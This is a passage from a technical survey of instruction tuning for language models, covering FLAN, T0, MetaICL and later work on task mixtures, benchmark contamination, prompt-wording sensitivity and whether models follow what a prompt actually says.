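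The tasks also have to differ from each other. Min and colleagues trained one model on 13 datasets of many kinds and another on 13 datasets about sentiment, topics and hate speech. The first averaged 45.6 on new tasks and the second 38.8. GPT-2 without the extra training scored 38.2 with the same demonstrations, so training on the narrower datasets had almost no effect.

The evidence on how many templates to write for each dataset is mixed. FLAN did about equally well with one, four or ten. For T0, going from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of 11 test datasets and narrowed the spread between prompts on 7. Adding prompts that reverse the task brought further gains on most datasets. Sanh and colleagues think their prompts may have helped more because they are more varied. For example, one is written from the point of view of an administrator of the website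 Quora who wants to merge duplicate questions. This explanation is still a guess, because the two models also differ in size and type. But writing several versions of a prompt takes little effort, and neither team found that it hurt performance.

### Instructions, demonstrations or both

FLAN's gains could come from training on many tasks, even without instructions. Wei and colleagues tested this by training two more versions. One was trained on only inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence and its French translation. For the other, they added a tag naming the task and dataset before each input. The table shows results on held-out clusters.

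| Training prompts | Test prompts | Inference | Reading comprehension | Questions without a passage | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Input only | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Dataset name | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Dataset name | Dataset name | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |

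The version trained on inputs alone was at a disadvantage because it had seen no instructions before the test. The model in the last row is a fairer comparison because its format was the same in training and in the test. It still averaged 8 points less than FLAN. It did better than FLAN on inference, but only because it scored 83.9 on CB, which has 56 examples. Without CB, both average about 54 on inference, so the instructions made no difference there. They mattered for reading comprehension, factual questions and translation.

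FLAN improved further when Wei and colleagues trained and tested it with up to 16 demonstrations in the prompt. Its average score rose in every task cluster, with the largest gains on tasks with long or open answers, such as translation and describing a table in words. On Natural Questions, the score rose from 18.6 to 27.2. Scores also varied less between templates, with the standard deviation on CB falling from 14.7 points to 4.4. However, scores fell on some datasets. FLAN lost about 4 points on the third round of ANLI, whose examples were so long that only six fitted into the prompt.

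MetaICL shows that a model can also learn to pick up tasks from demonstrations alone. In the main test, Min and colleagues trained on 61 large datasets and tested on 26 small ones. The channel method, which scores the input rather than the label, worked best. With it, training raised the average score from 43.1 to 49.1, about the same as the 48.6 of GPT-J, which is eight times as large and had no such training. In a smaller test on 12 tasks, a model trained with instructions but no demonstrations scored 37.1, MetaICL without instructions scored 40.4, and MetaICL with instructions scored 43.2.

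Definitions and examples give a model different information, and which helps more depends on the task. In the Natural Instructions experiments, adding a definition to a one-sentence prompt raised BART's score on classification from 7 to 50, while adding examples raised it only to 14. For question writing, examples helped more, raising the score from 27 to 53, while a definition raised it to 35. A few examples can show what a question should look like, but they often don't make clear where one class ends and another begins.

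A model also has to practise with the kind of prompt it will later receive. Wang and colleagues trained versions of T5 with 3 billion weights on different parts of their instructions and tested each version on all of them:

| Training prompts contained | Test: definition only | Test: two examples only | Test: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
| Two examples | 22.4 | 49.3 | 52.3 |
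| Both | 42.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |

The model trained only on examples performed very poorly when given just a definition. A model trained on both kinds of prompt scored at most 3 points lower than one trained for a single kind.

Instruction tuning also helps when a model is later trained on labelled data. Wei and colleagues trained soft-prompt vectors for FLAN and its base model on eight tasks from clusters that FLAN had not seen. With 32 examples per task, FLAN averaged 78.1 and the base model 63.8. The base model needed the full training sets to reach 79.2. Instruction tuning on other tasks therefore helped FLAN nearly as much as thousands of labels for the task itself helped the base model.

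### What counts as a new task

How well a model does on "unseen" tasks depends heavily on how different they are from the training tasks. Mishra and colleagues tested BART under four definitions of what counts as a new task, using ROUGE-L to score its answers.

| Left out of training | BART without instructions | BART with instructions | GPT-3 with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random tasks from each category | 13 | 32 | 24 |
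| All tasks that involve writing questions | 6 | 17 | 33 |
| All tasks from the science dataset QASC | 37 | 51 | 22 |
| Only the task of writing questions for QASC | 20 | 56 | 33 |

BART scored 56 on writing QASC questions after training on question writing for other datasets. It scored 17 on the whole question-writing category when its training data contained no tasks of that kind. The two scores cover different sets of test tasks, so not all of the difference comes from the training data. But BART fell behind GPT-3 on the test that required the most transfer.

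BART's lead in the other rows is also less certain than it looks. The instructions included examples of wrong answers, and removing these raised GPT-3's score on the random split from 24 to 44, but BART's only from 32 to 35. The test also used a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered for following instructions, so it doesn't clearly represent models without such training.

The other projects drew the line in different places:

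| Project | What stays out of training |
|---|---|
| FLAN | The tested cluster and any that closely resemble it, with a new model for each test |
| T0 | Four types of task at once: inference, working out what a pronoun refers to, sentence completion, and word meaning in context |
| MetaICL | The tested datasets; in four of seven splits, also every task of the same kind |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | Twelve categories, and every other task made from the same source datasets |

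FLAN's rule is strict, but no single model had all the published abilities. T0's results all come from one model that anyone can download. Sanh and colleagues also took related tasks into account, leaving sentence completion out of training partly because it is similar to inference. Super-NaturalInstructions also addresses overlap between the texts used in different tasks. Writing questions about a passage and answering questions about it may be in different task categories but use the same passages, so a model could benefit from texts it has already seen.

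MetaICL's gains on classification depended heavily on the choice of training tasks. With ordinary label scoring, it averaged 43.4 on classification after training on other classification tasks, and 38.1 after training on tasks of other kinds. GPT-2 without this training scored 37.4, so nearly all of the benefit came from practising classification.

These rules don't cover a model's original training. Sanh and colleagues point out that many web pages contain trivia questions with their answers, which amount to training data for factual questions. A task left out of instruction tuning may therefore still have appeared in the model's original training data.

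### Building a mixture in 2026

Instruction tuning is now a standard stage in developing general-purpose models, and most people start with a model that has already been tuned. People who start with an untuned open model, or need a model for a particular language or field, still have to put together a mixture of instruction data.

The contents of instruction-training mixtures have changed since FLAN. For Portuguese, *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) lists a mixture of about 874 million tokens, 80% of which are general instructions. Another 4% teach structured output, 3% mathematics with worked steps, and 2% calling functions in other programs. Translation makes up 0.7% and summarisation 0.03%, though these were FLAN's two largest clusters by number of datasets. Developers also generate more of the data with other models. *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using strong models to rewrite simple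 instructions into harder ones with extra conditions.

Developers should choose tasks by listing everything the model will have to do, then adding many kinds of related tasks. Ruyi2's developers sorted their instructions into a three-level scheme covering more than 20 fields, and used small trial models to decide how much of each to include. The older experiments suggest that adding a new kind of task helps more than adding another thousand examples of an old one. Each task needs several instructions that differ in length and tone. Some should include demonstrations, and some should swap the task's input and output.

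Large datasets need a limit. In the part of Super-NaturalInstructions that *ADAPT* (2025) uses, translation alone has 394 tasks and 73 million tokens. *ADAPT* proposes learning each task's share during training, under a fixed budget of tokens. Chanda, Sureka and colleagues (2026), in *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations*, instead compute the shares in advance for 309 tasks from FLAN, T0 and newer collections. They fine-tune a model on each task separately and measure how well it predicts the answers of every other task. With S_ij as the resulting similarity of tasks i and j, and p_i as the share of task i, they look for the shares that maximise

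β × Σ_i p_i × (Σ_j S_ij) − (λ/2) × Σ_i Σ_j S_ij × p_i × p_j

The first part rewards tasks that resemble many others. The second penalises giving large shares to two similar tasks, such as two inference datasets. The constants β and λ set the balance between the two parts. The final mixture included 206 of the 309 tasks.

The table shows average scores for Alibaba's 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 across three training runs and six benchmarks, which test reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

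| How the examples were divided | 25,000 examples | 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| The same number for each task | 36.7 | 41.2 |
| In proportion to the size of each task | 37.0 | 41.3 |
| Random draw from all examples | 39.5 | 39.8 |
| Selected for similarity to each benchmark (LESS) | 45.0 | 46.1 |
| Computed shares | 48.2 | 51.7 |

Equal and proportional shares scored almost the same. A random draw from all examples should contain each task in proportion to its size, so the mixtures in the second and third rows should be nearly identical, yet their scores differ by 2.5 points at 25,000 examples. Smaller differences therefore mean little. The computed shares lead by more than 2.5 points on Qwen3.5, but by only 1.2 to 1.5 points on two older models. The main results also omit the models' scores before fine-tuning, so they rank the mixtures without showing how much any of them improved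 the model. One strength is that Chanda and colleagues set the shares without looking at the benchmarks, whereas LESS trained a separate model for each benchmark.

The test should be just as independent of the mixture. Suppose a company wants a model for customer messages, and its training tasks include sorting messages by topic, summarising them and extracting order numbers. Before training, it could hold out the task of judging how urgent a message is, along with any similar task and any other task built from the same messages. It can use a second held-out task, such as detecting whether a customer wants to cancel, to choose the limit on large datasets and the length of training. The company would then test the finished model once on the urgency task, using several differently worded instructions, and report the average score. If it changes the mixture after seeing the result, the urgency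 task has become development data and the company needs a new test.

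## Where instruction tuning stops helping

Instruction tuning improved FLAN on new tasks only when the model was large. Wei and colleagues tuned models of five sizes and tested them on inference, factual questions and commonsense reasoning, which they had left out of the training data. The models with 68 and 137 billion weights improved substantially, but those with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion weights did worse than before the tuning.

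### Small models

Wei and colleagues suggested that learning about 40 tasks used up a small model's capacity, while a larger model had room left to learn to follow instructions in general. If so, training a small model on 1,800 tasks should harm it even more. In *The Flan Collection* (2023), Longpre, Hou and colleagues combined FLAN's data with T0's prompts, Super-NaturalInstructions and new tasks in reasoning, dialogue and programming. They trained five sizes of T5 on between 8 and 1,836 of these tasks to produce Flan-T5 models. Google also trained PaLM, a left-to-right model with 540 billion weights, on the collection to produce Flan-PaLM.

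The main test was MMLU, which was not in the training data and consists of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Accuracy kept rising as tasks were added, up to the full 1,836, for every T5 except the smallest, so even the second-smallest, with roughly 250 million weights, had not run out of capacity.

FLAN's original data doesn't explain the difference on its own. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned only on that data, answered 41.4% of MMLU questions correctly without demonstrations, compared with 25% for guessing.

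Architecture may be part of the explanation. FLAN's base model processes text from left to right, whereas T5 processes the whole input in both directions before generating output. Meta's OPT-IML, a left-to-right model with 175 billion weights, scored 49.1% on MMLU after training on much the same tasks as Flan-T5. The T5 with 3 billion weights scored 50.3% after training on the whole collection. But the two models also differ in their original training, and Longpre and colleagues think their own more varied prompts helped too. Small left-to-right models can also benefit, as MetaICL did with 770 million weights.

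The starting point also matters. An untuned T5 scored barely higher on Super-NaturalInstructions than copying an example's answer, so almost any tuning would have helped. Tuning could more easily lower the score of FLAN's base model, because Wei and colleagues tested that model with prompts written for an untuned model. None of these comparisons changes one factor at a time, so the cause is still unknown.

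The limit of 8 billion weights no longer holds in practice. SemIf-4B, one of the open imitations of Jev, uses a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, without further training, to choose from whatever options the caller lists.

### Tasks that only require finishing a text

FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven commonsense and pronoun tasks phrased as sentence completion. Wei and colleagues argue that instructions add little to such tasks because completing sentences is already what the model did in its original training.

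The gap between the two models varied widely by task. On four of these tasks, they scored within about a point of each other. One of FLAN's three wins was on COPA, where it scored 90.6 and the base model 90.0, a difference of less than one of the 100 questions. On StoryCloze, the story-ending test, FLAN scored almost 13 points higher. On ReCoRD, which asks for a name missing from a sentence about a news story, FLAN scored 67.8, while the base model reached 87.6 with one demonstration. Instruction tuning can therefore help or hurt on completion tasks, so a developer who scores continuations of a text should test the untuned version too.

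### More tasks and more kinds of prompt

In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on new tasks rose with the logarithm of the number of training tasks. Each doubling added about the same amount, so going from 900 tasks to 1,800 would help about as much as going from 9 to 18. On tasks in the training data, accuracy peaked at around 200 training tasks and then fell slightly, though it fell less in larger models.

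The number of tasks is also a poor measure of variety. By the paper's count, more than 1,500 of the collection's tasks come from Super-NaturalInstructions, but leaving out that source lowered MMLU accuracy only from 47.3% to 46.8%. Leaving out the part of T0's data that FLAN lacked lowered it from 47.3% to 44.7%, even though that part has far fewer tasks.

How the prompts were built had larger effects. The table shows results for the 3-billion-weight T5, with and without demonstrations in the test prompt. BIG-Bench Hard consists of 23 tasks on which PaLM had done worse than people.

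| Training data | MMLU, none | MMLU, with | BIG-Bench Hard, none | BIG-Bench Hard, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Flan Collection | 50.3 | 52.4 | 26.2 | 39.3 |
| Without prompts that contain demonstrations | 47.3 | 38.7 | 27.6 | 30.8 |
| Without reversed tasks | 41.7 | 41.2 | 18.4 | 24.2 |
| Without adjusting the shares of the sources | 45.4 | 45.8 | 15.1 | 24.3 |
| Without worked reasoning | 47.5 | 46.9 | 18.2 | 30.0 |
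| FLAN's data from 2021 only | 41.4 | 34.8 | 28.1 | 28.3 |

Including reversed tasks, such as writing a question for a given answer, raised MMLU scores by 9 to 11 points, even though the collection already had many tasks.

Longpre and colleagues found that including demonstrations in as few as 5% of training prompts improved results on prompts without them, and that leaving demonstrations out of 10% of training prompts improved results on prompts with them. They had expected a trade-off between the two kinds of prompt. Any share between 10% and 90% worked well. On BIG-Bench Hard without demonstrations, however, the model did slightly better when its training had included no demonstrations, and training on FLAN's old data gave the best results.

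### What a model learns from instructions

A model that improves after instruction tuning may have learned to follow instructions, or it may have learned only what a valid answer looks like. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested this by removing information from the instructions. They trained a 770-million-weight T5 on several versions of Super-NaturalInstructions. In one version, they reduced the definition of each classification task to a list of its labels and deleted the definitions of other tasks. In another, they kept the definitions but replaced the correct example with a wrong answer in the right format.

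Training on either version worked almost as well as training on the originals. Wrong examples made hardly any difference when each task had up to 50 training examples, and only a slight difference when it had 200.

Much of T5's gain from instruction tuning came from learning the format of the answers. Before tuning, only 27% of its replies to classification tasks were one of the permitted labels, and 12.8% were correct. After training on a single example per task, 97% were permitted labels and 43% were correct, about the same as the 42.6% expected from picking a permitted label at random. Among replies with a permitted label, about 47% were correct before tuning and 44% after, so this small amount of training improved only the format. With 200 examples per task, accuracy rose to 52%, which is higher than random guessing would produce.

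Format errors also distort comparisons between models. On the classification tasks, T0 was right 34.0% of the time and Tk-Instruct 44.3%. When Kung and Peng restricted both models to the permitted labels, T0 rose to 51.3% and Tk-Instruct to 47.1%. This doesn't make T0 the better model, because this Tk-Instruct was a small version trained on ten examples per task. But some of T0's poor performance on Super-NaturalInstructions came from answering in the wrong format, which constrained output can fix without any training.

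The experiments are weaker evidence that models ignore instructions, because neither version removed all information about the task. Models trained without full definitions still had two correct examples in each prompt, and those trained on wrong examples still had the definition. Wrong examples in the test prompts lowered every model's scores, mostly on analogy tasks.

A later test with Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a wide range of user instructions, gave a different result for written answers. Reducing the definitions in the test prompts lowered Alpaca's score on classification by 3.4 points. Removing them lowered its score by 9.6 points on tasks with written answers, where no list of labels could replace the definition.

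In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and OLMo, on 1,030 good responses without the requests that had prompted them. They then gave the models new requests and had a language model compare the responses with those of models trained on both requests and responses. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

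| Training | Llama 2, win rate | OLMo, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Responses without requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Maths word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The models must have learned the connection between requests and responses in their original training. Before instruction tuning, Llama 2 gave a request's real response a higher probability than a random good response to another request in 80.4% of cases, compared with 77.4% after tuning. The untuned model's problem was that it gave other kinds of text, such as a second request, an even higher probability.

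Training on one narrow task also produced general instruction following. A model trained only on poems could answer a question about how US states got their names without writing a poem. Chess was the exception, because models trained on it answered almost everything with a chess game.

Hewitt and colleagues then tried changing the untuned model's probabilities by hand, without training. For each word w after a text x, they multiplied the model's probability by one from a set of rules:

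p(w | x) = p_model(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the results add up to one. The rules make the end of the response more likely as it gets longer, penalise words that have already occurred, and raise or lower the probability of 15 fixed words, such as "I" and "should", which the model often used when it refused to answer. If a rule adds 4 to a word's score, that word becomes e⁴, or about 55, times as likely relative to a word the rules leave alone. With these three rules, Llama 2 won 24.4% of the comparisons. Of the three responses the paper prints, only one answers its question well, which gives an idea of how low a bar 24% is.

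These results concern ordinary requests, such as questions and recipes, for which a model has seen many examples in web text. They don't show whether a model will apply an unusual label definition. FLAN did better on new tasks when it was trained with instructions than when it was trained with dataset names. Hewitt and colleagues advise testing a model trained for a single purpose as thoroughly as a general chatbot, because it may follow other kinds of requests too.

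### Whether the new tasks are really new

Wei and colleagues searched FLAN's original training data for test items and found nearly all the passages from two reading datasets, DROP and SQuADv2. But for SQuADv2, both the question and the answer appeared for only five of more than 11,000 items, so FLAN could rarely have memorised an answer.

Such a search can't detect training on other examples of the same task. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, looked for this kind of training by comparing models' results on old and new datasets. They tested 12 models, including five versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, on 16 classification datasets. Models were much more likely to beat a classifier that always gives the most common label if the dataset was released before their training data was collected. On datasets with no sign of earlier exposure, they rarely beat it by a statistically significant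 margin.

The accuracy of fine-tuned models on the new datasets showed no relation to release date, which suggests that these datasets are not simply harder. Between two successive versions of GPT-3, performance improved on datasets from before 2021 but fell on later ones. This result is more difficult to explain without contamination, because better instruction following should have helped with both.

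Li and Flanigan also searched the instruction data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two models based on Meta's LLaMA. Alpaca's data contained eight examples of film-review classification, and Alpaca scored 14.6 points above LLaMA on that task. But its largest gain, 24.2 points, came on a dataset for which they found no examples, so this part of the evidence is weak. The study also stops at GPT-3.5, so it doesn't show what the models of 2026 can do with a new task.

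Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, treat practice on the test task as legitimate but argue that it makes comparisons unfair. Many developers now mix instruction data into a model's original training, so even a "base" model may have practised answering questions. They tested 56 base models on MMLU and on GSM8K, the primary-school word problems, and fitted the accuracy A of each benchmark with the formula

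A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

Here C is the computation used in the original training, c is the level (on the log scale) below which a model only guesses, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the lead of the newer models at equal computation. θ was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Training every model on the same large set of similar questions reduced it to half a point on both.

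The question format accounts for much of the newer models' lead. When a program scored the full text of each answer, newer models had no significant advantage on MMLU or on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. With lettered options, they led by 7 points on MMLU, 12 on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. The newer models had become better at answering multiple-choice questions, but had not necessarily gained knowledge.

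Small models that seem unable to do new tasks may have the knowledge but be unable to use it in the format of the test. On MMLU, older models began to beat random guessing at about 10²² operations of pretraining. When they were also trained on 64,000 similar questions, they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations of pretraining, a sixteenth as much.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, apply the same idea to mathematical reasoning. Giving every model the same practice is difficult here because the choice of practice data alone can change accuracy on a set of 500 competition problems by more than 16 points. They therefore let each model practise on the benchmark itself, in two steps:

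1. The model repeatedly tries to solve one problem with a known answer, and training rewards correct attempts. This teaches it the format.
2. The model answers each benchmark question several times without access to the correct answers. Training rewards the answer it gives most often.

Before this practice, models fine-tuned for mathematics scored on average 27 points higher than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model they were built from. Afterwards the gap almost disappeared, although models trained on solutions by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept a lead. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning reflected only familiarity with the task. To rule out overfitting to the test questions, they trained on one half of a benchmark and tested on the other, with nearly equal results. But their practice is reinforcement learning on mathematics, much like the training behind several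 of the fine-tuned models. The base model may have caught up by learning the same skills, in which case the earlier gap reflected a real difference in skill.

Checks for reused test questions have become more thorough. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates, and tasks with the same meaning in different words. Such a check can find a paraphrased test question, but it does not rule out ordinary practice on the same type of task. The best remedy for that is to give all models in a comparison the same practice.

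### Benchmark tasks and users' requests

A model can do well on held-out datasets and still disappoint its users. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on responses written by people and on people's rankings of the model's own responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) compared the 175-billion-weight version with copies of GPT-3 trained on FLAN's and T0's data. On requests from OpenAI's customers, human judges preferred InstructGPT's responses to the FLAN copy's 78% of the time and to the T0 copy's 79% of the time (both ±4 points).

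Training on FLAN's or T0's data still helped. Both copies of GPT-3 trained this way did better than plain GPT-3, and about as well as GPT-3 with a prompt containing demonstrations that put it into an instruction-following mode. The comparison favours InstructGPT, because OpenAI had trained it for this kind of request. Judges who had not contributed to its training data also preferred its responses, so the result doesn't depend on the tastes of those who did.

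The preference doesn't carry over to classification or extraction. Longpre and colleagues point out that training on human feedback had improved open-ended responses but worsened performance on many traditional language tasks. A developer who wants labels for 100,000 reviews should therefore measure accuracy on labelled reviews rather than rely on a ranking of chatbots.

### Current training and unfamiliar instructions

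Developers now usually combine these methods. They first train a model on instructions with good responses, as Google did with FLAN. They then use preference training, which makes the better of two responses to the same request more likely. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The Allen Institute for AI used all three stages for Olmo 3, which it released in November 2025 with its training data and code.

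Reinforcement learning is simplest when a program can check the result, such as the answer to a mathematics problem or a limit of 100 words. *VerIF* (2025) extends it to instructions that code can't check. Its training data contains constraints on length, keywords, format, content and style. Code checks some of them, and a language model, QwQ-32B, judges others. The trained model satisfied the instructions in 84.5% of the prompts in IFEval, a test of checkable constraints. This fell to 76.2% when training left out the code checks and 74.7% when it left out the language model's judgments.

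The two studies of unfamiliar constraints differ on how far this training transfers. *VerIF* reports clear gains on most of IFEval's constraint types, including some outside the five in its training data, though the gains were larger for types in that data. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduces IFBench, a test built from constraints that models had not encountered in training. It reports that most models had overfitted to a small set of familiar constraints, and that IFBench remained difficult even after training aimed at following constraints.

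The results probably disagree because the two tests differ in how closely they resemble the training data. IFEval's constraints are similar to those in *VerIF*'s data, while IFBench's were chosen to be different. BART likewise scored high on Natural Instructions when its training had included similar tasks and low when it had not. IFBench covers only constraints that a program can verify, and its creators admit that some are contrived. A program can't verify a rule such as "go by the reviewer's own conclusion", so a developer who depends on one has to use labelled examples to test whether the model follows it.

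## How much the wording matters and whether the model follows it

A model's answers should stay the same when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning, for example from "Does the review mention the price?" to "Does this review say anything about the price?" If "price" is replaced with "service", the prompt asks a different question and the answers should change. These are separate tests, because a model that ignored the question would pass the first and fail the second.

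### Changes of layout and wording

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how accuracy changes when only the prompt's layout changes. They varied punctuation, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options, but kept the instruction, the demonstrations and their order fixed. They tested Llama 2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 on 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and computed the spread for each task, defined as the accuracy with the best layout minus the accuracy with the worst.

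With ten random layouts per task, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and on several tasks it exceeded 70. In one of these, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights sorted passages into four kinds of stereotype. It was right 4.3% of the time when the prompt introduced its fields with "passage:" and "answer:", and 82.6% without the two colons. Sclar and colleagues used label scoring here, so unparseable replies don't explain the gap.

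Layout still mattered with larger models, more demonstrations or instruction tuning. The layouts that worked well also differed between models. In 14% of cases where the Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion weights differed by at least 2 points with one layout, switching to another layout put the other model ahead by at least 2 points.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, varied the instruction itself. GPT-3.5 wrote about 5,000 paraphrases for 25 tasks, and the team removed those that had changed the meaning. One-word edits sometimes had large effects, and could help one model while harming another:

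| Instruction | Flan-T5, 780 million weights | Flan-T5, 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Write a word that excludes the letter … | 54% | 19% |
| Write a word that lacks the letter … | 12% | 81% |

On 15 of the 25 tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues found two paraphrases that ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. This was partly due to the choice of tasks. Ten of the 25 were word puzzles like the one in the table, which the team picked because models did badly on them. The rankings agreed much better on the remaining tasks, which were mostly reasoning tasks.

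### How much of the effect comes from the scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of this sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates for each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 under label scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. When the model wrote its own answer and Gemini 2.0 Flash compared it with the correct one, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. The paper reports a remaining range of 17 points, but twelve scores with that range can't have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the correct figure is probably 1.7.

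The ranking of models also became more stable. When the template changed, the rankings of four open models had an average correlation of 0.30 with label scoring and 0.92 with the judge. A judge isn't always necessary, since a script that recognised equivalent expressions gave equally stable results on competition mathematics. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) supports the argument with 140,000 replies from four models, in which differences in accuracy between output formats largely matched differences in how often a program could parse the answer.

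So some of the scores understated what the models could do. But a developer whose program reads labels from the model's probabilities still gets the unstable labels, regardless of what the model would have written.

Individual answers also changed more often than you would expect from the averages. For each benchmark, people checked one model's answers to 50 questions under all twelve templates. The model was right with some templates and wrong with others on 27% of the questions, and on 48% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Prompts with equal accuracy may therefore not be interchangeable. If a model classifies 80 of 100 reviews correctly with each of two prompts, its answers can still differ on up to 40 reviews.

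### Recent models

Several measurements from 2026 suggest that strong models depend less on wording. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared three prompts on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test: one with no added instructions, one that assigned the model an expert role, and one that prescribed a format. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, the results with all three prompts were equivalent to within 2 points. But the leading models in the study answered 97 to 99% of the questions correctly, which leaves little room for a prompt to make a difference.

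*CombEval* (2026) gave models counting problems in a fixed template and in a rewritten version with the same meaning. Accuracy was similar for both, but GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a Gemini 3 Flash model solved some problems in only one version. The newest models in the study were more consistent.

A strong model can still fail with a particular prompt. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to 98.7% of the cases in a legal classification task when given the benchmark's standard prompt with demonstrations, although only about half of the cases were positive. With a simpler prompt, it answered "yes" 45.5% of the time. On five tasks with the standard prompt, GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored above 87% on all five. Testing only the standard prompt would have made GPT-5.4 look bad at legal classification.

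### Reporting results over several prompts

Testing several prompts protects against such a conclusion. The table gives invented accuracies for two models that classify the same reviews with five prompts that mean the same thing.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 79 |
| 2 | 71 | 77 |
| 3 | 80 | 78 |
| 4 | 62 | 76 |
| 5 | 78 | 80 |
| Mean | 75 | 78 |
| Standard deviation | 8.7 | 1.6 |
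| Spread | 22 | 4 |

On average across the prompts, B leads A by 3 points and its scores vary much less, but a researcher who used only the first prompt would report that A leads by 5.

Which number to use depends on the purpose, as Mizrahi and colleagues point out. A company that will put one fixed prompt into its software cares about the best result, which is 84 for A and 80 for B. It should then test the chosen prompt on new examples, because the highest of several scores is partly luck. The mean is more suitable for a general comparison of models. For a product whose users write their own prompts, Mizrahi and colleagues combine the two:

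combined score = best × (1 − (best − mean))

With accuracies as fractions, A scores 0.84 × 0.91 = 0.76 and B scores 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.78, so A's higher peak accuracy doesn't make up for the prompts on which it does badly.

The spread can only grow as more prompts are added, so a report should state how many prompts it covers. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 to 20 layouts would raise the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also recommends reporting the exact template, the settings used to generate text, the order of the items and the rule for combining the results. Researchers should fix the prompts before the test so that they aren't tempted to drop the ones that did badly.

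Writing the variants takes little work. Mizrahi and colleagues found that leaving in faulty automatic paraphrases hardly changed the ranking of the models. But a prompt that works well for one model needs to be tested again on another. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which trained models on different templates, the best single template was the same across models on only about 30% of datasets.

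### Prompts that ask for something else

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested whether the meaning of a prompt matters for natural language inference on RTE, with "yes" and "no" as the answers. They wrote more than 30 templates. Some described the task, and others asked for something different or had nothing to do with any task. The table shows zero-shot results for T0++, a version of T0 trained on additional datasets.

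| Text between the two sentences | Correct inference labels |
|---|---|
| "Are we justified in saying" | 78% |
| "Is that grammatically correct?" | 78% |
| A complaint about inflections and Middle English | 72% |

All the sentences in the dataset are grammatical, so if T0++ had judged the grammar as asked, it would have answered "yes" every time. Only 52.7% of its answers would then have matched the inference labels.

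Webson and Pavlick also trained several models on 4 to 256 labelled examples, and the models learned as fast with irrelevant templates as with proper instructions. This is less surprising than the zero-shot result, because the labelled examples already define the task. The label words mattered far more than the template. With 32 examples, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22 points lower when "no" stood for "follows" and "yes" for "doesn't follow" than the other way round.

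The prompts still had an effect, since nearly all the models did much worse with no text between the two sentences. T0++ also did better on average with proper instructions than with any other kind of template, although some misleading templates worked just as well.

The study assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant instructions. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, comparing paid participants with T0++, Flan-T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the instruction was the complaint about Middle English, people gave the correct inference label 79% of the time and the models between 67% and 83%. People who see two sentences and the choices "yes" and "no" apparently guess that they should compare the sentences, so it isn't strange for a model to do the same.

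Results differed for misleading instructions, which Webson and colleagues tested on sentence pairs where the stated task and the inference task had opposite answers. People mostly followed the instructions, while T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to do inference anyway. GPT-4 was closer to people overall but inconsistent. When asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, GPT-4 always gave the inference answer, which the participants never did.

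### Negated instructions and reversed labels

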